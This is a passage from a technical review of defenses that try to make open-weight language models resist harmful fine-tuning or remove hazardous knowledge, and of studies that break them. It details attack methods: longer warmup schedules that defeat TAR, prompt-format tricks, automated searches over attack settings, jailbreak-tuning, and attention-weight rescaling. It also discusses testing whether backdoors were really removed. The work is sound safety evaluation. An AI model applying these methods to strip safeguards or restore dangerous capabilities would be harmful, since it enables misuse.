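The researchers also fine-tuned on data unrelated to the harmful behavior, and this brought back much of what both defenses were supposed to have removed.

### Why a gentler start defeats TAR

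Qi and colleagues came up with the longer warmup by asking why TAR stopped some attacks. They plotted the attacker's loss during two of the attacks that often failed, and found that it rose sharply in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that the model breaks, and the attack has to continue from a damaged model. If so, an attacker only needs to take smaller steps during this early period.

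A simplified example shows how this could happen. Imagine a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, which is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The larger $k$ is, the steeper the bowl. The gradient is $kw$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta k w_t = (1 - \eta k)\, w_t$$

The weight moves toward zero only if $\eta k$ is below 2. Suppose $k$ is 300,000. At the peak learning rate of these attacks, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, each step multiplies $w$ by −5, so $w$ lands on the other side of zero, five times as far away, and the loss grows 25-fold. In the first step of a 100-step warmup, however, the rate is only $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and $w$ shrinks by 6 percent.

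In a real model the steepness changes as the weights move, so warmup helps if the model reaches a flatter part of the loss surface before the learning rate gets too high. With this value of $k$, the rate would cross the limit around step 10 of a 30-step warmup but not until around step 33 of a 100-step one. AdamW, the optimizer in these attacks, rescales its steps, so its limit is different, but it also diverges if the learning rate is too high for the local steepness.

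The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. The researchers used it to design a new attack. With that attack, as expected, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. This result is more convincing than just seeing spikes and failures occur together.

The explanation is still incomplete. The new attack changed two things at once, the length of the warmup and the falling learning rate that follows. The warmup must be responsible for the calmer start, because the learning rate doesn't begin to fall until step 100, but the fall may have contributed to the attack's reliability later on. The unstable attacks also sometimes succeeded, depending on the seed. If the explanation is right, the successful runs should have had smaller spikes than the failed ones, but the paper plots only one curve for each attack, so readers can't check this. The paper's main text uses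 the word "suspect" when it blames large gradients, while an appendix calls the explosion "the key reason" for TAR's effect. The evidence better supports the main text's more cautious wording.

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the mechanism differently. They trained TAR to keep the model's entropy high during an attack, which should hold the attacker's loss on a high plateau. A model that guessed evenly among all 128,256 of Llama 3's tokens would have a loss of about 11.8, and in the developers' own 1,000-step example the attacker's loss never fell below 7. Qi and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that an early spike "makes sense" for a method with this aim. So the two accounts may describe the same events, with a run reaching the plateau after the explosion. But if TAR's weights blocked learning throughout the attack, a gentler start should not have helped so much.

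TAR's developers had dropped an earlier training objective because it disrupted only the start of an attack, but the final version seems to have kept some of that weakness.

The same explanation might account for LoRA's success. The product of LoRA's added matrices is zero at the start of training, and the learning rate was low for LoRA, so the first steps would have changed the model very little. A simpler possibility is that TAR's protection did not carry over to LoRA because all the attacks simulated in its biosecurity training changed the full set of weights. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

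Anyone testing whether a backdoor is gone faces the same problem. If the treated model breaks in the first steps of retraining, the old behavior won't return, and the treatment will appear to have removed the backdoor. Before interpreting the result, an evaluator needs to check that the retraining worked, for instance by confirming that the loss fell.

### How the question is put

Qi and colleagues raised the WMDP score of the first TAR model, v1, without any fine-tuning. WMDP is usually run by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token after each question. Tested this way, v1 got 24.0 percent of the biology questions right. Adding a single special token that marks the beginning of a text raised its score to 39.8 percent.

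They also put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. The model then tended to reply in sentences instead of starting with a letter, so the researchers had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers judge which option each reply chose. They counted a reply as wrong if it made no clear choice. By either method, v1 scored above 45 percent. Changing the question format was enough to recover much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to have removed.

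TAR's developers had meanwhile found a mistake in their own training data. The ordinary text meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained many passages about biology, so one part of the training had partly counteracted another. They removed these passages and released v2, which fixed the problem. The new version scored between 24 and 28 percent in all four combinations of chat formatting and start token, and its score did not jump when the researchers read its full replies.

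The lesson also applies to backdoors, because researchers measure their attack success rate with prompts in a particular format too. A rate of zero in one format does not guarantee zero in another.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

The v2 model's low score came with damage to its ability to answer harmless questions. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked that none was relevant to weapons. The v2 model often answered them with strings of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several alphabets.

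They measured this by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the answers' perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 16 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. The undefended model's answers averaged 3.8, v1's 5.0 and v2's 16.4. With a start token in the prompt, v2's average rose to 91.6. These numbers may understate the damage, since repetition is easy to predict. One v2 answer, to a request to define enzymes, ended by repeating "1." over and over.

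A model that cannot explain what microbiology is will also do badly on questions about dangerous microbiology, so the good WMDP result does not show that TAR removed the hazardous knowledge in particular.

The damage went beyond biology. The next table gives results on three tests of general ability and two of harmful compliance. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better on those two.

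| Test | Undefended | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

For these figures, the researchers ran each test with and without the start token and reported the model's better result. In the less favorable format, v2 solved 0.1 percent of the GSM8K problems and none of the programming tasks.

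TAR's developers had measured the general knowledge of their biosecurity model with MMLU, where the loss is about 11 points. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. The drop is probably larger because GSM8K's math problems require several sentences of coherent working, while MMLU requires the model to pick one letter. In a sample answer to a problem about selling duck eggs, v2's output started close to the right subject but turned into gibberish within a few words.

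The increase in harmful compliance is perhaps the most surprising result, since TAR is a safety method. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have caused the model to lose some of its original tendency to refuse, as other fine-tuning can. The biosecurity version of TAR was not designed to strengthen refusals, but a developer who used it to make a model safer would have made the model more compliant with harmful requests in general.

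A defender could therefore pass a fine-tuning test by making the model much less useful. The utility constraint that researchers apply to attacked models makes just as much sense for the defended model before any attack. It also makes sense for a model treated to remove a backdoor, because a model that no longer produces coherent text will no longer carry out its planted behavior either.

### How an average hides a failure

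The average over 28 attacks in TAR's main results table largely hid the two in which LoRA defeated the defense. Such an average depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluators include. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and two bring it to 60, the average is 27.5 percent. With 14 attacks of each kind, it would be 42.5 percent, even though the model and the attacker's best option would be the same.

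Qi and colleagues point out that many of the attacks actually used were similar. In biosecurity, 20 of the 28 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset and varied only settings such as the learning rate, optimizer and batch size. Such attacks will often succeed or fail together, so counting them separately makes the evidence look broader than it is. Qi and colleagues argue that security claims should emphasize the worst case, which here is the two LoRA attacks.

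Averaging over random seeds can also hide a successful attack. In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues run each attack three times and average the results before averaging over the attacks. This is better than running each attack once. But if two runs left the model at 25 percent and a third brought it to 61 percent, the average for that attack would be 37 percent, even though an attacker would keep the third model.

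An average is useful for estimating what would happen to someone who picked an attack from the list at random, but it has little to do with an attacker who can read the results before choosing.

Reporting the best attack also has a drawback, because the maximum of several noisy results tends to rise with the number of attempts. The undefended model should therefore get the same number of attempts, as it did in the RepNoise experiments. For TAR, lucky guessing is not a serious worry. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and a model that guesses at random will usually score within two or three points of 25 percent, so a run that reaches 60 percent has recovered real knowledge.

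## Longer attacks and automated searches over attack settings

Qi and colleagues chose their changes to the attacks by hand, and they arrived at the longer warmup by studying how TAR stops an attack. Two other test designs don't depend on how a defense works, so researchers can use them to compare many defenses under the same conditions. The simpler one runs the same attack for longer. The other has software try dozens of combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result.

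### The same attack for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning. SAM-unlearning trains a model to unlearn harmful answers in a way that small changes to its weights should not reverse. They applied each defense to four chat models (Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B). They then attacked every defended model with LoRA at three peak learning rates, which made 72 runs, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models for comparison.

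Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, or 3,375 steps of eight examples. The researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates an answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies with a harmful request and how useful it is, and averaged the scores over 1,000 requests that the attack had not trained on. They measured ability by accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

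In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rises averaged 0.372, and the largest was 0.520. Their size is better evidence than the count, since a model that starts near zero can hardly become less harmful, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defenses had made almost no difference.

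Other runs turned out differently. The next table shows four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Ability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 and 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 and 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 and 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 and 0.378 |

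The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, perhaps because it undid some damage from the defense. CTRAP is a self-destruction defense, but the attacked model lost only about 13 percent of its capability, so an attacker would have a somewhat weaker model that complies with harmful requests.

VAA did more damage to the attacked Qwen3 model. The model's ability score of 0.255 is about what guessing would give, since most of the questions have four options. The low harmfulness at the end of that run therefore partly reflects a broken model. An attacker would have stopped earlier, when harmfulness was higher, though by then the model had probably lost some of its ability too.

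VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. However, the defense had already lowered Zephyr's ability score by more than a third, from 0.664 to 0.425, before the attack. Nobody looked for an attack suited to this model, so the result shows only that VAA held against one recipe at three learning rates.

### How much did the extra length matter?

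Zloczower and colleagues present their results as evidence that defenses erode under continued training. But in most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first of the three passes, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so most of these defenses had begun to fail well before the attack became unusually long. The experiment shows that they are weak against an ordinary, competent attack, but it gives less evidence about whether a defense that survives the first thousand steps will fail later.

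The curves are also a poor way to estimate the least training an attacker needs. Warmup took up the first 337 steps of every run, so the learning rate was still rising at the step 104 measurement. Someone who planned to train for only 100 steps would raise it much sooner. For the same reason, reactivation tests that measure how quickly a backdoor can return should use separate short attacks, because the early part of a long one may make the treatment look better than it is.

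The experiments have other limits. The researchers ran each combination of defense, model and learning rate only once, and Qi and colleagues found large differences between seeds. All the attacks used the same dataset, and the second and third passes only repeated examples from the first. The researchers also built the defended models themselves. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which its developers designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, so its failure here is weak evidence about the original version. None of the six defenses comes from the information-removal template.

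These gaps matter more for individual results than for the overall pattern. With a single seed, chance could have produced the exception on Zephyr or exaggerated one of the failures, but it is unlikely to have produced large rises across four models and six defenses.

### Letting software choose the attack

Zloczower and colleagues varied the learning rate and kept the other attack settings fixed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program to search for settings. It covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended. For eight of the benchmark's nine attacks, the program ran 40 trials on each model, or 6,720 in total, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next combination of settings.

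The search covered the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024), the schedule, the prompt format and, where relevant, the size of the LoRA matrices. The researchers discarded every trial in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by more than 10 percent of its starting value, then kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. This approximates the constrained maximum that defines a durability claim, with the floor $u_{\min}$ set at 90 percent of the model's starting MMLU-Pro score.

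When the researchers ignored the floor and picked the most harmful result of full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59 to 18 percent.

Even with the floor, at least one attack raised each of the 21 models above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six attacks that fine-tuned on harmful data had similar averages across the models, between 0.76 and 0.84. The strongest was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples.

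The ninth attack optimizes the numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. It took too much computation to include in the search and had milder effects on the larger models. Still, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning also fail without it, when an attacker manipulates their prompts or internal activations.

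### What the search found about TAR

Among the five defended models, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of this gap came from formatting, since the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22 percent of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model judge the full replies, TAR's score rose only to 0.24.

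A model can get a lower harmfulness score just because its answers are weak. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.76 on average, and the one with 8 billion scored 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. TAR's lower score is at least partly due to refusals. Its attacked models still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model, so some of the safeguard survived.

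The search may also have underestimated what an attacker can do to TAR. It did not vary the length of the warmup, one of the changes that made Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR reliable. The ability limit could also have disqualified a successful attack because of a few unlucky answers. Ten percent of a score of 0.18 is only about ten of the test's 560 questions, and such a score varies by roughly that much by chance. For a heavily damaged model, it would be better to measure ability with more questions or to set the floor in absolute terms.

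### Tuning the defense as well as the attack

Hossain and colleagues also built 21 defended models of their own by applying seven defenses to three models. On two of the three, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defenses changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, brought the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

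These failures are weaker evidence than attacks on models that the defenses' own developers released. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in the team's initial check, either in the team's implementation or in the original code. CTRL damaged general ability, but so did training on the same data without CTRL's method. In both cases, the attack results may reflect a defense that was not working properly before the attack.

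A developer could object that the defenses needed better settings, and the researchers tested this for Booster and a version of TAR. They first weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful data. At the benchmark's usual 16 examples per step, this amounts to about 20 harmful examples. The test then had three stages:

1. The program searched for the most effective weak attack on the undefended model.
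2. It searched for defense settings that best resisted that attack.
3. It searched for new attacks, both weak and strong, on the resulting defended model.

The third stage makes the test informative because it lets the attacker respond to the tuned defense. Tuning did help against weak attacks. With Booster, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. With the TAR variant, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defenses also usually reduced the model's general ability less. But against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still ended at 0.82 or higher.

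So these defenses have some use. Booster might protect a company whose customer conversations happen to include a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone who deliberately trains on harmful data. Anyone who claims durability needs to specify which of these two cases the claim covers.

### Which attack settings matter

If some settings hardly affect an attack, evaluators can leave them out of the search and use their compute on the others. Hossain and colleagues tested two settings, the optimizer and the number of harmful examples, in separate 70-trial searches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With AdamW and 64 harmful examples, the best attacks scored around 0.63. Adding two other optimizers to the search did not produce a stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. Raising the number of harmful examples to 3,000 increased the best scores to around 0.7.

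The added optimizers were SGD, the simplest kind, and AdaFactor, which needs less memory than AdamW. Their poor results support AdamW as a default choice. However, the model was undefended, so the experiment could not detect whether a defense changes the gradients in ways that affect some optimizers more than others. The search with three optimizers also had the same number of trials as the search with one, so it explored each less thoroughly.

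An attack with 64 examples may fail where one with 3,000 would succeed, so the amount of data matters when judging other results. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant. A LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

This is still a short list. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers do not yet know in general which attack configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant. A search over forty combinations is much better than a single attack, but it misses any setting its designers leave out, as happened with warmup.

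### Scoring the whole attack

Both of these studies compare models largely by their most harmful or final state. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses when the safeguard fails. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if they end up equally harmful. They propose a measure called the tamper resistance integral, which adds up a model's performance over the whole attack:

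$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ the length of the attack. $S(t)$ is safety, which the researchers define as the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and $C(t)$ is the model's average accuracy on three tests of general ability. The paper's formula omits the division by $T$, but the published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the run.

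Suppose two models have a constant ability of 0.6, and their safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when their safeguards fail, so the product of ability and safety drops from 0.42 to 0.18. In a 500-step attack, the model that fails after 400 steps scores 0.372, and the one that fails after 50 scores 0.204. Comparing only their final states would show no difference.

Multiplying safety and ability at each moment also prevents a model from getting a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. A serious drawback is that the measure penalizes self-destruction defenses when they work as intended and make the attacked model lose its ability. It also favors models that had little knowledge of biology to begin with. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which had no defense, ranked first of eleven with a score of 0.358.

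The attacks ran for 500 steps at a single learning rate, with a check every 100 steps. TAR ranked last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8 percent of the WMDP questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. The TAR model must often have failed to give a valid answer, so its safety score is weak evidence of whether it still had the knowledge.

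Dahlgren and Muhamed consider latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model while disturbing its internal activations, the best of the three defenses they tested. The LAT model scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. This difference of 0.005 is too small to mean much, since changing the batch size alone moved the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022. The LAT model was also built on Llama 3, so Llama 3.1 isn't quite the right reference model.

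The underlying idea is still useful because a full curve shows both how long a safeguard lasts and what the attack does to the model. Reducing the curve to one number hides some of this, so evaluators should publish separate curves for safety and ability.

### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defenses resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders test these defenses, the best ones resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Defenses that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

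The gap is real, but the two figures use different units. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which is within the range that outside testers report. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint of the same paper and give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. TAR is the clearest case where developers claimed thousands of steps, and they have since reduced their claim to hundreds.

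The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. One step may use eight short examples or hundreds of long ones, and the computing power it needs depends on the size of the model. Casper and colleagues list tokens, computing power and human effort as alternative measures. They point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Taking ten times as many steps would then add little to the cost of a serious attempt at misuse.

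### Filtering the pretraining data

The largest reported increase in resistance came from filtering the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns language and facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from this data. O'Brien and Casper also worked on the overview of open problems just described. The team's strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of all documents. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and others on the unfiltered data.

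The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted the attacks throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses applied after pretraining.

A filtered model comes close to a model that never had the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which is slow. The effort this takes corresponds to $C(M_{\text{never backdoored}})$ in the backdoor comparison. It sets a standard for methods that claim to remove something after training, and the earlier defenses in these tests fell far short of it.

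The attacks were long but varied little. The researchers did four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. The published curves average the four runs. The researchers say they tried to make the attacks as strong as possible, but acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

They also ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, and conclude that it is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these full fine-tuning runs costs about $50. Getting suitable data may be a bigger obstacle. The attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make.

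The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an attacker could get around the missing knowledge by adding a search tool. Filtering also seems to work only for specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another team that had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

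### Retesting the filtered models

In October 2026, an outside team published an attack on the same filtered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). They changed how the weights represent the model, without changing any of its outputs, and then fine-tuned it.

The change is to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies a set of numbers called queries by another set called keys. If the attacker multiplies all the query weights by a constant $\alpha$ and divides all the key weights by $\alpha$, the products stay the same, so the model behaves exactly as before, but fine-tuning affects it differently.

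Take the query weights $W_Q$, with gradient $g_Q$. After the rescaling, the stored weights are $\alpha W_Q$ and their gradient is $g_Q/\alpha$. A step of SGD moves the stored weights by $-\eta g_Q/\alpha$. To see what this does in the original units, we divide by $\alpha$ once more. The keys work the other way round:

$$\Delta W_Q = -\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\, g_Q, \qquad \Delta W_K = -\eta\,\alpha^2 g_K$$

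With $\alpha = 8$, the effective learning rate is 1/64 of normal for the queries and 64 times normal for the keys. The rescaling therefore gives two groups of weights different learning rates, and it takes only one pass over those weights and no extra data.

The researchers trained the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps of SGD and repeated each attack with three seeds. The next table shows how many steps a typical run needed to first reach 60 percent accuracy on the training questions, then the average final accuracy. Accuracy fluctuated, so a run could pass 60 percent and end below it.

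| Model | Steps to 60% | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 8$ | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, $\alpha = 1/24$ | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous text. The researchers conclude that the resistance reported for filtering is an artifact of how the weights represent the model.

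The results don't support such a strong conclusion. A model can memorize its training questions, so the held-out questions are a better test of whether it has regained knowledge of the subject. On those, rescaling reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap may be real, but three seeds are too few to tell. The main comparison also rescales only the filtered model. If rescaling helps the unfiltered model learn faster too, filtering may still offer some protection.

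The attack is also much shorter than the original, trains on questions instead of scientific documents, and uses SGD. The formula above holds only for plain gradient descent. AdamW adjusts the size of each weight's step, so it would respond differently to the rescaling. The new study therefore hasn't shown that an attacker can undo in 293 steps what previously took 10,000. It does show that a comparison of learning speeds can change, or even reverse, because of a choice unrelated to what the model knows.

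The paper also makes a theoretical argument about removal. If a model's last layer computes a weighted sum of useful features, a defender can set the weights to zero so that the output carries no information about the right answer. But the features remain, and Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which a single training step restores the ability. This weakens the theoretical argument for RepNoise, which Rosati helped make in 2024. To support a claim of removal, researchers need to measure how long the information takes to come back, even if they have shown that it is missing from one part of the model.

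### Filtering in other models

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance.

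For the largest model, recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations each) and cost at most about $80. The original training took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, so the attacker needed less than half a percent as much computation. Smaller models needed less, with at most 0.44 exaFLOPs for a model with 150 million parameters. But an attacker with the right data can evidently still cheaply teach a model knowledge it lacked from the start.

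*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) aims to improve on filtering. During pretraining on filtered text, it regularly adds steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted material, in this case medical research from PubMed. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions.

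If that result holds up, the treated model is harder to teach than one that never saw the material. Missing knowledge can't explain the extra resistance, so something about the weights must be slowing the training. TAR's resistance was also of this kind, and much of it disappeared when Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. The 20-fold figure, which comes from the developers' own tests, therefore needs checking with other schedules, other optimizers and rescaled weights.

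## Recovery after training on unrelated data

If a model becomes harmful after training on harmful text, the attack may have restored an ability the model still had or taught the ability from scratch. Counting training steps helps tell these apart, but the attention rescaling showed that learning speed also depends on things unrelated to what a model knows. Another option is to train the model on data that could not have taught the behavior. If the behavior returns anyway, the model must have kept the ability.

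Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has truly unlearned an ability, training on data with no information about that ability should not restore it. This only works if the data really are unrelated, which is hard to verify by reading them. A reference model provides a better check. If a model that never had the ability goes through the same training and doesn't gain it, the data did not teach it. Let $T$ stand for the training run and $s$ for the score on the suppressed ability. Removal then predicts, apart from random variation,

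$$s\big(T(M_{\text{treated}})\big) \le s\big(T(M_{\text{never}})\big)$$

where $M_{\text{never}}$ is the model that never had the ability. A clearly higher score on the left means that the treated model kept something. A low score on the left is much weaker evidence of removal, because other data or more steps might still have restored the ability.

### RepNoise and TAR after harmless training

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set was selected from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, for an earlier study of which harmless data break safety training. The other paired harmless questions with answers in a changed persona and tone. After training on either set, the model largely went back to answering harmful questions.

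Both sets are unrelated to harmful topics, but researchers had picked them because they weaken refusals. Many harmful requests, such as asking for an insulting message, also need no special knowledge, so a fluent model could answer them once it was willing. The result therefore shows that RepNoise's protection is easy to undo. It is less conclusive about whether harmful information survived, because there was no reference model without that information.

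The test of TAR measured expert knowledge, which a model can't supply just by being willing to answer. Qi and colleagues repeated their attack with the longer warmup, but replaced the hazardous biology text with TAR's retain set, the ordinary text on which the model was supposed to keep its abilities. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions largely recovered with both the developers' code and the standard trainer.

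However, this attack ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples, and some of that text may have helped with biology questions. TAR's developers had found many biology passages in an early version of the retain set. The treated model was also badly damaged, so the training may have repaired its general ability to answer questions.

### A comparison with a model that never saw the data

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided most of these problems by studying image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They trained the reference model on only the other 49,500 images.

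The main test used unusual airplanes. A classifier recognizes a typical airplane whether or not that picture was in its training data, so its accuracy on typical pictures doesn't show whether it has forgotten them. The reference model classified just under half of the unusual airplanes correctly.

Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to about the same level. Fine-tuning the treated models on the retained images alone then raised accuracy on the forgotten images from around 50 percent to nearly 100 percent for three of the methods. One of these was Random Relabeling, which trains the network to give the forgotten images random labels. The same fine-tuning did not change the reference model's accuracy on the forgotten images.

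The retained images included 4,500 other airplanes, so they were related to the forgotten ones. The reference model accounts for this, because its accuracy shows how much a network can learn about the forgotten pictures from the retained ones. It also accounts for the possibility that fine-tuning only repaired a damaged classifier. Repair alone should have returned accuracy to about 50 percent, so the increase beyond that must have come from the forgotten pictures themselves.

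The contrast was similar when the 500 forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. Applying TAR as a second stage after other unlearning methods added no resistance.

Fine-tuning on unseen images from the same dataset restored less than fine-tuning on the retained images. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with only one unlearning method, but the result suggests that an evaluator without the original training data may underestimate what is left after unlearning.

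### What distinguishes the methods that resist

Some unlearning methods held up better, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They measured the distance between each treated model's weights and those of the original model. Methods that had moved the weights further were generally more resistant. They also tested models on the straight line between the two:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{treated}}$$

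As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from the original model's to the treated model's. Performance collapsed at intermediate values of $\lambda$ for the reference model and the more resistant methods. It did not collapse for SCRUB, a vulnerable method, which suggests that SCRUB's treated model was still close to the original.

To test this account, the researchers designed methods to push the weights away. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retained images. This method and one that directly maximizes the distance resisted recovery much better than the earlier methods. A third method created a large barrier along the line but moved the weights less, and it resisted recovery less well on CIFAR-10.

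This is good evidence that distance matters for these methods, but distance is not a reliable test of removal. Rescaling a language model's attention weights can move them a long way without changing the model's knowledge or behavior. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because adding noise and retraining goes part of the way toward training from scratch.

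### Loosely related text

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive, so most studies have to base their arguments on what the fine-tuning data contains. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2025) used text that was related to the forgotten material but did not contain the answers to the test questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then applied five unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each treated model on general facts about the three main characters, asked it to continue 15 passages from the excerpt, and scored the overlap with the real text from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, lowered the score to 0.19, and fine-tuning on the character facts raised it to 0.78. Models treated with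 the other four methods scored between 0.44 and 0.72 after the same fine-tuning. The character facts don't reveal the novel's exact wording, so most of the wording must still have been in the weights.

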